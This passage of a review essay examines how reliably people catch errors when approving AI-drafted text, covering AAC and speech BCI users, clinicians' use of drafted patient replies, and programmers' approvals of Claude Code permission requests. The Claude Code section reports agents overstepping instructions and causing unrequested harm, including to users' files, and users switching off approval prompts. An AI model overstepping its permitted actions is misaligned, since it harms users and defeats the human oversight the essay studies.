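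A test with fixed drafts also doesn't count correct drafts that go out of date during review. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and a user who reviews each draft for five seconds misses 60 of the faulty ones. The conversation also moves past 2 percent of the 900 correct drafts in that time, so she says 18 things that no longer fit. If she takes 15 seconds per draft, she misses only 40 faulty ones, but the conversation moves past 8 percent of the correct ones, so she says 72 things that no longer fit. Her total number of faulty or outdated statements rises from 78 to 112, but an untimed test would record only the drop in missed faulty drafts from 60 to 40.

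A wrong dose could injure someone, which is more serious than the moment of confusion caused by a late joke. A nurse who has asked about medication will also usually wait for the answer, so it stays relevant while the user reviews it. For a message like that, the untimed test gives a better idea of how the gate will perform, provided the user spends the available time checking the message.

Interpreters and subtitlers work under time pressure that such tests leave out. A simultaneous interpreter has to judge machine suggestions while the speaker keeps talking, and a subtitler has to correct live subtitles before they reach the screen or soon after. Both are outside reviewers who can compare the text with the speech they hear. A fair test would measure how often they pass on a wrong suggestion and how often they make the same mistake without a suggestion. None of the experiments above tested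 either group.

An untimed test may be less misleading for experienced users. In another experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the countdown. The countdown's effect on how often they followed bad advice was small enough to be due to chance, apparently because people who had worked under it kept up the faster pace after it disappeared. Someone who has reviewed drafts in conversation for years may likewise tap quickly in a quiet laboratory out of habit. Untimed tests are more likely to overstate reliability when the participants are new to the device or are speaking people standing in for AAC users.

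## What records from deployed systems show

Records from systems in daily use avoid some of the weaknesses of a test because reviewers are doing their own work at their own pace. The fullest records come from hospitals where AI drafts replies to patients' messages, and from Claude Code, the programming assistant whose permission requests Anthropic tried on 1,053 paid testers. But nobody planted errors in this daily work, so the records usually show what reviewers did but not whether they were right.

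### What a log can record

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) explain how such a log works in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. When a physician at UC San Diego Health opened a patient's message, she saw an AI draft and two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply". The software recorded when she selected the message, started a reply and sent it. The researchers called the time between selecting the message and starting a reply "read time", and the time between starting the reply and sending it "reply time".

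Neither interval shows how carefully she checked the draft. A read time of 30 seconds might mean that she compared the draft with the patient's chart, that she read the patient's message twice and ignored the draft, or that a nurse interrupted her. If she checked the text after clicking "Start with Draft", the checking counted as reply time. By default, the software added a line stating that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message, so that line isn't evidence of a careful review.

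Comparing an AI draft with the reply the clinician sent shows how much the clinician changed, but not why. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Dutch hospital. The draft advised a patient who had had norovirus to send in a stool sample once the virus had cleared, which could take three weeks. The clinician told the patient to wait four weeks. The change may have corrected a mistake or just made the advice more exact, and telling which requires medical knowledge.

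### Drafted replies to patients

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the hospital pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts lightened their work.

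*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found average draft use of 20 percent or less across the pilots. One pilot reached 35.8 percent in a follow-up period after nurses joined, but its clinicians used only 2.6 percent of the drafts with little or no editing.

These pilots date mainly from 2023 and 2024 and used GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* describes one of the first and reports 20 percent use of the drafts after five weeks. The time clinicians spent reading and writing did not change, but their scores for workload and emotional exhaustion improved.

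The randomized pilot by Tai-Seale and colleagues gives the best estimate of how the early drafts affected clinicians' time. In 2023, 25 physicians got the drafts immediately and 27 got them three weeks later, while 70 colleagues who had not volunteered did not get them. Across 10,679 replies, the drafts increased read time by 21.8 percent and reply length by 17.9 percent. Reply time fell by 5.9 percent, but the true effect could be anything from a 16.6 percent fall to a 6.2 percent rise.

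Before it had drafts, the first group typically spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds replying. The estimates amount to about six more seconds of reading and perhaps four fewer of replying. The extra reading suggests that physicians looked at the drafts. But a person reading 240 words a minute gets through only 24 words in six seconds, and one draft that Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce is 103 words long. Physicians may have read the rest while editing, or skipped it in drafts they could see were useless.

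Some of the edits look like successful review. In one draft, the AI offered to write a prescription for a new dose of a weight-loss drug. The physician kept the pleasantries but replaced the offer with a concern about the strength of the dose and a question about side effects. But the researchers chose only three such examples, which don't show how often physicians made this kind of correction.

The Dutch study shows that counting clicks can overstate how much clinicians use drafts. In 2024, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies and started 58 percent of them from the draft. But more than half of those replies had less than a 10 percent word match with the draft, so clinicians made real use of it in only about a quarter of all replies. Use also ranged from 21 percent in oncology to 100 percent in orthopedics, even though the departments had the same software and instructions.

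The Dutch clinicians saved no time overall. When they kept a substantial part of the draft, they took 19 seconds longer to start the reply than when they began with a blank page, but 14 seconds less to write it. The total times were 153 and 157 seconds. The clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

### How many of the drafts were wrong

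A Stanford study, *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), estimated the share of AI drafts with errors. The researchers collected 146,681 sets of a patient's message, the AI's draft and the clinician's reply from late 2024 and early 2025. A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts and found errors in 57. The share among all drafts is probably lower, because the researchers included extra drafts that an automated check had flagged. The physician reviewed the drafts rather than the replies that clinicians sent, so 57 is not a count of errors that reached patients.

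Someone could measure a real catch rate from records like these by marking the errors in a random sample of drafts and then checking which ones remain in the replies. This is slow work for a physician, and software is not yet a good substitute. The better version of the automated check that Chen and colleagues built matched the physician's error labels exactly for only half of the 100 messages.

Without this step, figures on editing can greatly overstate how reliably a gate catches errors. Suppose a third of drafts are faulty and clinicians send only 2.6 percent of all drafts nearly unchanged. By the approval-rate formula, they must be stopping or changing at least 92 percent of the faulty ones. But some of those changes may leave the error in place, as happened in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. Ignoring a draft is safer than editing it badly because none of its text goes out, although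 the clinician may still pick up a wrong idea from it.

### The Dartmouth analysis

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, worked with 146,000 real exchanges between patients and clinicians from 2020 to 2024. No clinician in the study edited a draft, and the hospital did not allow the researchers' models on live messages. The study is therefore not a record of clinicians reviewing AI drafts, although Dartmouth's press account, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a portal that uses AI to draft responses.

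The researchers used 144,000 of the exchanges to train models. They then had various models draft replies to test messages, and used another model to estimate how much a clinician would have to add and delete to make each draft match a clinician-written reply. A score of 1 means that the draft needs no editing, and 0 means that none of it is usable. In 300 test cases, the clinician-written reply was the one the patient had received. In another 300, nurses wrote new replies with no time limit, and a further 100 cases used partly synthetic messages.

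The best models scored about 0.25 on the partly synthetic messages, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 25 to 26 percent reduction in editing. The best training method averaged only 0.15 when scored against the replies patients had actually received. These are estimates of editing work, and the study did not time anyone. Dartmouth leaves measuring the time doctors spend editing to future research, despite the title of its article.

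A draft can also score low without being wrong. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored just 0.24. A clinician would apparently rewrite most of a competent colleague's message too, so heavy editing in a hospital's log may reflect taste as much as error.

Some of the differences were systematic, though. Models without special training or instructions included treatment or testing plans in 82 percent of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 19 percent of their replies. The models asked about symptoms in 2 percent of drafts, and the clinicians did in 36 percent of replies. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug reported constant nausea. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A hurried reviewer could easily approve the diet advice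 because nothing in it shows that a question is missing.

### Permission requests in Claude Code

Programmers show almost the opposite pattern. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a request. Most of these rules are very broad. Five percent of users allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially the same. A quarter of interactive sessions started with requests switched off. The 97 percent figure therefore covers only the requests that users still saw.

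Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, but concedes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Those safe requests could explain nearly the whole rate, since even a perfect reviewer approves almost everything when faults are rare. Dangerous commands seem uncommon. Anthropic compiled a set of only 52 real examples of Claude overstepping its instructions, drawn from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward.

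The standing rules are better evidence of fatigue, since people wrote them to avoid being asked, though a programmer working on a disposable copy of a project might reasonably write them too. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people check depends on their trust in the assistant, the importance of the task, the time available and the possible consequences. They also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue.

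Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. This shows that they don't approve everything by reflex, but it doesn't show that they are better at catching errors in plans. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach or wants to add something. Changing course at that point also takes little effort, because the work has not begun.

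A plan also gives her more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval requests show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes contain much more information. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so a user could read the request carefully and still not know what she was approving.

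That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action went through automatically without anyone reviewing it, for example because the user had switched off approval requests. In 31, the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). The reports leave out harmful commands that users refused, so they cannot be used to calculate a catch rate.

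Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded each session and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This is some evidence that harmful actions get past human approval in ordinary work. But users chose the mode themselves and may have based that choice on the task. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions and don't show how many harmful actions users stopped.

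### Why clinicians and programmers differ

In the most comparable figures, clinicians used 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no editing, while programmers approved 97 percent of commands. Much of this gap is probably due to the quality of what they were reviewing, since most commands are harmless and many of the drafts had real faults. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, 40.3 percent of 139 general drafts had weaknesses in how they delivered information. Clinicians also need a reply to suit them because they sign it, whereas programmers usually only need a command to work.

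*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on software that writes clinical notes from the audio of medical visits. Physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words and left 14.9 percent of the notes untouched, although these figures were available for only 960 of 7,545 notes. The notes may have needed less editing because the software worked from the visit itself, or physicians may have found long notes too much trouble to correct.

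The effort of refusing probably matters too. A Dutch clinician who ignored the draft finished just as quickly, but a programmer who refuses a command interrupts the work and may have to explain what the assistant should do instead.

The stakes are a weaker explanation for how often people refuse. A clinician has good reason to be careful with a patient's health, but a command can also destroy months of work. Yet programmers refuse plans more often than commands, even though a plan does nothing until the commands run.

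The number of requests is harder to rule out as an explanation. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite research in which clinicians handle up to 20 messages a day, while Anthropic writes of dozens or hundreds of permission decisions. The larger number would fit growing fatigue. But an assistant that asks about everything will mostly ask about harmless things, so one would expect even a fresh reviewer to approve most requests.

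Draft quality and the burden of refusing a draft seem enough to explain most of the difference, and habit probably adds an unknown amount. Separating these causes would require checking a random sample of approved outputs for errors and comparing reviewers who see the same share of faulty drafts but face different burdens when they refuse one.

An AAC user, like the clinician, reviews personal messages that she could word in many acceptable ways. She also finds approving much easier than refusing, as the programmer does, so a high approval rate in her log would be just as hard to interpret.

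### Records from speech systems

No published log or incident report from a spoken system appears to measure missed errors. By far the largest record is the home speech BCI user's ratings of his own sentences, which include only the errors he noticed. Weinberg and colleagues' log of accepted suggestions and Lingraphica's timings also don't count the wrong sentences that users approved without noticing the error.

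Incident reports are likely to miss most of these errors. A programmer whose files disappear will eventually look for them and may file a complaint. But if the man at lunch approves "Yes please, bring the car round" when he wanted to walk, his sister fetches the car and has no reason to think anything went wrong. Even if he notices the mistake, he may decide that correcting it isn't worth another minute of typing.

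A speech device could at least log corrections, such as "No, I meant the car" right after a sentence about a card. Counting them would give a minimum number of errors that the user missed. The true number would be higher, particularly among the slowest typists, who have the most reason to leave a mistake uncorrected.

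## Whether approved words are the speaker's own

If the man at lunch approves "Yes please, bring the car round", his sister will take the words as his. But he may have had only a vague wish to get home, and the idea of the car may have come from the draft. Philosophers who write about speech brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) have asked when such a sentence belongs to the speaker, and the answer affects what counts as an error at an approval gate. Their work is conceptual, and the evidence from users comes from interviews, a small trial of AI suggestions and one researcher's record of his own conversations.

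### Accurate decoding and hazy intentions

Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, distinguish two kinds of accuracy. A speech BCI is technically accurate if the implant detects the neural activity that goes with a word, the software works out the matching mouth movements and sounds, and the synthesizer produces those sounds. It is semantically accurate if it says what the user wanted to say. Technical accuracy doesn't guarantee semantic accuracy, because a language model also fills gaps and replaces unlikely words.

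Semantic accuracy is also hard to judge because there is often no exact sentence to compare the output with. Maslen and Rainey say that speakers often have "hazy intentions". For example, a woman may know that she wants to agree with her friend, but her intention doesn't yet include any particular words, and she finds them as she talks.

They argue that movement differs from speech. Someone who steers a wheelchair across a room with a BCI has a clear goal and probably doesn't care which way the chair goes around the table, so the machine can choose the route. In speech, the wording corresponds to the route, and people care about it because it expresses something about them. This contrast is weaker for practical requests. A user who wants a coffee has a goal as definite as the wheelchair user's and may not mind how the device phrases the order.

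### What a veto controls

Maslen and Rainey also distinguish two kinds of control. Executory control is over whether and when the device speaks, including the choice of what to set in motion. Guidance control is over how the words are formed, which lets the speaker keep adjusting a sentence as it takes shape.

Some researchers have compared speech brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) with predictive texting. A phone may insert the wrong word, but the writer sees the draft and has to press "send" before anyone else reads it. The researchers expected continuous speech BCIs to have no such stage, so they recommended a veto that could stop speech already under way. Some speech BCIs now show the text first, with an approval gate that works much like the "send" button.

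van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, classify this kind of review as executory control, even though the user examines the wording. A simple case shows why. With four drafts on the screen, a user can make the device say any one of them or keep it silent. If she wants to say a fifth thing, declining the four will not produce it.

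Modifying a draft restores some guidance control, but how much depends on the method. Typing a correction lets the speaker choose each word, while tapping a "Hesitant" tag steers the draft but leaves the wording to the model. Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert (2024), in *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control*, describe a proposal to let users choose between language models that favor formal or informal speech. That choice would shape every sentence in advance, but only roughly.

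Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest that finer control would require the user to review the words continuously as the device produced them. Decoding would then have to be very fast and would probably rely more on prediction, which could increase the model's control over the wording instead of the user's.

### What counts as an error when no sentence was planned

Suppose the man at lunch wants to turn down the lift kindly but hasn't thought of a reason. One draft reads "No thanks, I could do with some air" and another "No thanks, I'd rather be on my own". Both refuse the lift, but the second might hurt his sister. He had planned neither sentence, so he can't tell which is wrong by comparing them with his plan.

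His hazy intention makes the review harder to score, but it still rules out many drafts. "Yes please" is an error because he had decided to refuse. A draft that says his doctor told him to walk is an error if no doctor did, even though he had no plans to mention doctors. The draft about being on his own is an error if it is untrue or if he would not want to tell her.

The difficult cases are drafts that go beyond what the speaker had decided but that he agrees with once he reads them. He may read "I could do with some air" and realize that this is true. If that counted as an error, ordinary conversation would be full of errors, because people often discover what they think while talking.

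Frisch and colleagues propose several ways to judge AI-assisted sentences without requiring an exact match. A language model could compare the output's meaning with what the user intended, but the intention must still be known. Researchers could check whether the sentence achieved its purpose, but both refusals would pass because the car stays where it is. Users could also review their own logs and rate how accurate each sentence was and how much control they kept. This seems the best fit for hazy intentions, since the people who had them do the rating. However, they do it after reading the drafts, which may have changed their view of what they meant.

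### Owning a sentence and answering for it

Maslen and Rainey propose that a user owns a sentence if, after reflecting critically and knowing that the device helped shape it, she would endorse it as consistent with her values, desires and beliefs. If the sentence is out of character, she can still own it by giving reasons for standing by it.

Semantic accuracy is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for ownership. A BCI could voice an intrusive thought word for word, and the user might reject it completely. But people sometimes sincerely tell a friend "you took the words out of my mouth". *I, Robot?* reports a similar experience. Its lead author was describing how well done a pizza crust was when his personalized model suggested "doradito", an Argentine Spanish word that was not in its training data, and he recognized it as exactly what he would say.

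On this account, a user owns the words she would endorse on reflection, so tapping "approve" is only evidence of ownership. She might own a greeting she approved without reading, but not a sentence she read in a hurry and approved.

Maslen and Rainey's account seems too lenient as a standard for an approval gate. They ask whether the content represents the speaker, but a reviewer also has to decide whether to say it. *I, Robot?* reports remarks that its lead author's model made about his religious background. He might well endorse them as true of him and still not want to make them to a colleague.

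Reading the draft may also lead the speaker to endorse it. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues imagine a user who reads a draft that isn't quite what they meant and thinks, "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" Maslen and Rainey recognize this risk, which arises because people partly learn what they think by hearing themselves speak. Some experimental support comes from controlled studies, cited by Weinberg and colleagues, in which slanted writing assistants changed what people wrote and what they later believed. Asking users to reflect on the device's influence may help, but few people can do that in the middle of a conversation, and even those who knew a draft had influenced them wouldn't know by how much.

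Responsibility is a separate question. Maslen and Rainey hold that it depends on how much control the user had and what she could foresee. If she knows that her device sometimes garbles sentences, uses it in an argument anyway, and it produces an insult, she may be to blame for letting that happen but not for the opinion the insult expressed.

They had in mind devices without a draft stage. An approval gate makes it harder for a user to excuse an insult by saying the device made it up, because she could have read the sentence first. That is fair if she had time to read it, but less so if she had only four seconds and her eyes were tired. A gate can therefore expose her to more blame without giving her much more control over the wording.

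For serious decisions, Maslen and Rainey want a stricter check on the user's wishes than their definition of ownership requires. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues discuss consent to medical treatment, where a user may prefer a slower, more controlled setting and the other person can ask further questions to confirm the answer. They add that listeners should not keep doubting a user who has repeatedly confirmed an answer.

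### Rainey's later doubts about endorsement

In *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices*, Rainey (2023) returned to the problem and was less confident that endorsement could solve it. He is concerned with people who have become good at using their devices. A user who knows that her device distorts "s" sounds might want to say "That's some seriously strong espresso" but settle for "What a powerful little coffee". She might also go along with the model's predictions, even when they don't match the way she talks, because working against them is harder.

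The speaker would stand by her remark about the coffee, but only as the best she could do with that device. This is why Rainey writes that "endorsement may only go so far". The speaker's reasons for using those words include facts about the device that have nothing to do with coffee.

One objection is that ordinary speakers make similar compromises. Someone speaking a second language picks words she knows, and nobody concludes that her sentences aren't hers. Rainey accepts that a limited vocabulary constrains any speaker, so the difference may be one of degree. His examples are also hypothetical.

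*I, Robot?* gives a real example from its lead author. He was on the subway with a new acquaintance and had no signal, which his model needed. He knew the model was good at summarizing his research, so he waited to type his answer until his phone reconnected at the next station. He got the explanation he wanted, but he had timed his reply to suit the software.

Rainey's point implies that an approval gate's log will look the same whether a released sentence was the speaker's first choice or merely the best one available. He also notes that a listener may interpret a sentence in a way the speaker would reject, even if it came out exactly as she intended. She can't check for that at the gate because the listener hasn't reacted yet.

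Rainey doesn't conclude that people should avoid these devices. He thinks his doubts count least against therapeutic uses, where restoring the ability to communicate matters most. He asks listeners to interpret the words generously and to regard synthetic speech as a new practice rather than as ordinary speech passed through a machine.

### What users want from suggested words

The philosophers' concern with wording fits what AAC users said in *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023). Twelve users tried live suggestions from a language model for extending a short reply, answering a question about themselves and asking for help. They believed the suggestions could save time and physical and mental effort, but they considered it important that the phrases reflect their own style and preferences. Most found the suggestions very or extremely useful, although sometimes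 none of the options was suitable.

The three situations test ownership differently. A request for help has a practical goal, so a standard phrase may serve well. When the user answers a question about her own life, the model can easily invent facts, although she is well placed to spot them. When the model extends a short reply, it has to add something she didn't supply, so hazy intentions matter most here. Her ratings can show whether she liked the result, but not whether she would have said something else without it.

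An approval gate does little to address some of users' other worries. Weinberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AAC users feared that listeners would think they were lazy or inauthentic for using AI-generated replies. A listener who hears only the finished sentence can't tell how carefully the user chose it. *Aging Up AAC* (2024), a study of communication apps for autistic adults, describes AAC users as enthusiastic but cautious about language models, and concerned that the models could undermine their autonomy.

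In interviews that van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite, potential users of speech BCIs similarly wanted a language model that would let them express their personality and talk to loved ones in familiar ways. But they worried that a personalized model might reveal too much.

### One user's seven months of logging

*I, Robot?* is an autoethnography, a study that uses the researcher's own life as evidence. The lead author has used AAC full-time for more than a decade. From November 2024 to May 2025, he typed everything he said in face-to-face conversation into an app that saved it, producing 19,764 messages averaging 8.5 words. His team trained a version of GPT-4.1-mini on these messages, and he used its suggestions from June to August 2025.

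Saving the messages changed what he said. Within two weeks, he noticed he was avoiding swearing, dark jokes and gossip with the doorman. Once he went back to his old notes app to complain to a friend about a neighbor, because he didn't want a record of it. At other times, he held back jokes because he didn't want the model to learn them.

The team then removed messages that he did not want to disclose, and an automatic filter for offensive language removed another 269. He left out profanity and dark humor because he didn't trust the model to use them at the right moment and preferred to keep them for himself. As a result, the model learned from a politer version of him. An approval gate can't correct this kind of influence, because a reviewer can't approve a joke that the model never suggests.

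### What his acceptances show

During the three months of suggestions, he composed 6,564 messages and accepted AI text in 153 of them, or 2.3 percent. In 114 of those, he took every word of the suggestions he accepted. If his messages were as long as before, the accepted text made up about 2 percent of his words.

He used the suggestions selectively. While helping a friend debug code, he rejected 738 and accepted two, which added five words in total. In more than two hours at an airport, he rejected all 130. But on a visit to a technology company's research lab, he accepted complete suggestions nine times, adding 74 words to his explanations of his work.

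Selective use doesn't necessarily mean careful review. The app requested a new suggestion almost every time he pressed the space bar, and he dismissed it just by continuing to type. He may have read and rejected many of the unused suggestions and never looked at others. He also types about 31 words a minute on an ordinary phone keyboard without AI help, so declining a suggestion slows him much less than it slows someone who selects letters by eye.

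The 114 complete acceptances do not prove that he was careless either. They come from the small share of messages in which he used a suggestion at all, and he had most reason to use one when all of it fitted. Many were also short. Across all 153 messages, he most often accepted just one word. He could stop at any word, and in the other 39 messages he accepted only part of the suggestion.

Weinberg and colleagues take the complete acceptances as a sign that the model's output closely matched his intent. That is plausible, but some of the accepted outputs may only have been good enough, or may have added something he had not planned to say, as his model once did when he was describing a study.

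His own ratings were fairly positive, averaging 3.6 out of 5 for the suggestions' helpfulness and 3.9 for his control over how the app represented his voice, across 35 diary entries. But he also wrote that the model led him toward familiar topics and vocabulary and narrowed his expression. These can both be true, since he could reject any particular suggestion and still keep thinking about the subjects the model kept suggesting.

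Listeners also had doubts. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." At the time, he was writing about 98 percent of his words himself.

### Accepting help as the price of taking part

Some AAC users accept less control over their words because the alternative is to miss the conversation, as Weinberg and colleagues found in their study of humor and Gavin Clifton argues from his own experience. That choice is reasonable, but it carries a risk. AssistiveWare's *Let's look before we leap*, a position paper from a company that makes AAC software, points out that a likely reply to a question may not be what the user means. The risk is greatest when someone wants to say something unusual, because the drafts on the screen are less likely to be suitable. People with unusual opinions will therefore have to choose more often between replying in time and saying what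 they mean.

*AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship* (Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues, 2025) compares some uses of language models with facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper holds a disabled person's hand over a keyboard, supposedly to help them type. Blinded tests have found that the messages come overwhelmingly from the helper.

To illustrate the risk, Griffiths and colleagues had ChatGPT reply to someone chatting about the rain and a pub crawl, with no input from an AAC user. The replies were convincing but contained nothing personal. The researchers also gave ChatGPT a short profile of a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel comics and Manchester City, and it produced friendly remarks that fit the profile. If a relative or carer wrote such a profile, the remarks spoken in the user's voice could reflect the writer's idea of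 the user.

The comparison with facilitated communication is weakest for a literate adult who reads each draft and can easily refuse it, because the disabled person in facilitated communication has no comparable veto. It is stronger for a user who struggles to read or reject drafts, since her approval may show little more than that she pressed the button.

Children who are still learning language through a communication aid are another difficult case. Griffiths and colleagues argue that such a child may not have an already formed thought for the device to express. She needs time to produce an answer, and she needs experiences and conversations to form her opinions. If a model always offers finished opinions, she may approve them without having anything of her own to compare them with. She could also miss practice in being misunderstood and correcting herself with another person's help.

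The sound of the words matters to identity as well. *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, which has the same lead author as *I, Robot?*, distinguishes a person's choice of words from the device's accent, rhythm and tone. In a survey of 53 AAC users, most considered their synthetic voice adequate for practical purposes, but a majority gave it low ratings for how easily they could personalize it. Non-binary, transgender and non-US-born respondents reported a poorer match between their voice and their identity than other respondents did.

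The lead author, who lost his speech as a teenager in Argentina, went more than ten years without a voice that sounded like where he came from. He eventually created one with a commercial AI service and felt represented by it. After the company updated its model, the voice sometimes changed accent mid-sentence, so he could have approved every word and still not sounded like himself.

### What interviews and diaries cannot show

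Interviews and diaries are the best evidence on self-censorship, embarrassment and the feeling of being steered, which tap counts don't measure. But they miss errors the speaker didn't notice, as do the home speech BCI user's ratings of his own sentences. *I, Robot?*, for example, used a diary form to record a concrete moment when a suggestion had worked well or badly, which could not reveal a bad suggestion that the speaker had mistaken for a good one.

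Asking the speaker about a sentence later may not show whether the words were their own. If the man at lunch had only a vague reason for refusing the lift and approved the line about needing air, he may later remember needing air as his reason. He would then honestly tell an interviewer that the line was accurate, and the interviewer would record it that way.

One way around this would be to adapt the tests that discredited facilitated communication. A researcher could show an AAC user a picture that the model can't see, then ask about it. If the user approved the model's wrong guesses about the picture, the researcher would have found errors without relying on the user's memory. The test would work for facts, such as whether the picture shows a dog, but not for a reason or a joke that the user had not yet formed.

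To study those, a researcher would need to know what the user meant before any draft appeared. She could ask him to state his main point first, but doing so would make his intention clearer than it usually is in conversation. He would then probably catch more errors that contradicted it, and the result would overstate how well he reviews drafts when his intentions are hazy.

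## Changes to the gate that may help reviewers catch more errors

No published study appears to have measured whether changing an approval gate helps people catch errors in drafts of their own speech. Researchers have tested some changes on programmers, physicians and people solving puzzles. Companies have built others into products without publishing results, and several have only been proposed.

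### What the reviewer sees

A device could shade the words most likely to be wrong, so a hurried user knows where to look. Participants in *U-Lens* (2026) found it hard to judge directly which parts of a long AI answer were uncertain, and relied on cues in the text and on their own knowledge.

Cues about how far to trust a whole answer helped physicians who were consulting ChatGPT, but it is harder to give useful cues about single words. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested shading on individual words with 30 programmers who were correcting AI-written code. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the shading marked the words that programmers were most likely to change, but shading the words the model had considered least likely was no better than no shading.

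Shading words by the model's own probabilities failed because a word can be improbable without being wrong. In one example, the shading fell on a function's name, which was one of many acceptable names, while the mistake was a "1" that should have been "-1". In "I could do with some air", the words "some air" would be shaded for the same reason, since "a walk" would fit equally well. The better shading relied on corrections that other programmers had already made to the same code. A speech device has no such corrections for the sentence its user is about to say.

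A speech BCI could compare the neural signal with the language model's prediction and shade the words that came mostly from the model, since Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that the model can dominate the neural evidence. A drafting tool could shade details that appear in neither the user's input nor the conversation, such as a doctor's advice that the man at lunch never mentioned. Both ideas are untested. The closest evidence is a handwriting study that Vasconcelos and colleagues cite, in which highlighting recognition errors slowed people down and reduced the errors they left in.

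Shading can also draw attention away from the other words. Suppose a user normally catches 40 percent of errors, but with shading she catches 90 percent of the shaded errors and 10 percent of the rest. She does better only if more than 37.5 percent of the errors are shaded. If 30 percent are shaded, she catches only 34 percent of all errors.

Showing users what the system heard can also help them catch drafts that answer the wrong question. If the man at lunch can see on his tablet that the system heard "Shall I get the card?", he can discard the drafts without reading them. Lingraphica's app already shows the transcript, as does Draft One, Axon's software for drafting police reports from body-camera audio. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), officers can check the recording and its transcript while they edit. The guide gives no data on whether this helps. In conversation,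 reading the transcript takes a second or two.

Draft One also leaves a marked gap where the audio lacks a detail, and the officer can't submit the report until the gap is gone. A speech device could similarly offer "I take … tablets a day" instead of guessing the number. A gap is harder to overlook than a wrong number, but the user has to type to fill it.

Shorter drafts and fewer candidates leave less to check. At four words a second, four 20-word replies take 20 seconds to read, while two five-word replies take 2.5 seconds. The man could say "No thanks" first and add his reason while his sister responds. But short replies can sound curt, and offering fewer drafts makes it less likely that one fits. No study has shown whether reviewers use the time saved on reading to check drafts better.

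### What the reviewer does

Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's has more experimental support than most of these changes. In the alien puzzles, it made people less likely to follow faulty advice, but it took longer than most conversations allow. A quicker version would let a speaker tap "yes", "no" or "not sure" while the model writes its drafts. He could then compare the drafts with his answer, and the software could flag any that contradicted it. The tap would only help check whether a draft gave the right basic answer, so he could still approve one that mentioned the invented doctor.

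In *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2024) argues that officers should give their own account before they see any video, because later information can change what a person remembers. If the report is only a summary of the recording, the court has one source of evidence instead of two. He suggests that officers dictate their account, software transcribe and tidy it, and departments keep the audio.

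Draft One can let officers add details before it writes the draft. But it first analyzes the recording and suggests what to add, so their account isn't fully independent. Axon also doesn't store what they typed or dictated at that stage, so nobody can later compare it with the finished report.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes asking for a reason at high-stakes moments, with questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" This might interrupt a habit of approving, but the paper does not test it. Typing a reason could also take a speaker as long as typing the reply herself. A specific question she can answer with a tap, such as "Did you mean 10 milligrams?", would be quicker, but she could start tapping through it by habit too.

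Police departments can set Draft One to require officers to edit a minimum share of the words, between 10 and 40 percent. Moving words around counts, so an officer can meet the requirement without checking any facts. The physicians who edited faulty replies but still sent the errors show that the amount of editing is a poor measure of review. The rule would only hinder a speaker, because she would have to change even a good reply before saying it.

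Breaks and rotation are meant to reduce fatigue, and may suit subtitlers or robot operators, whose colleagues can take over. A speaker who takes a break from reviewing has to type everything or stay silent, because nobody else can take her turn. She could alternate between AI drafts and her own typing, which is close to the paper's suggestion of rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, though that too is only a proposal.

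### What needs review

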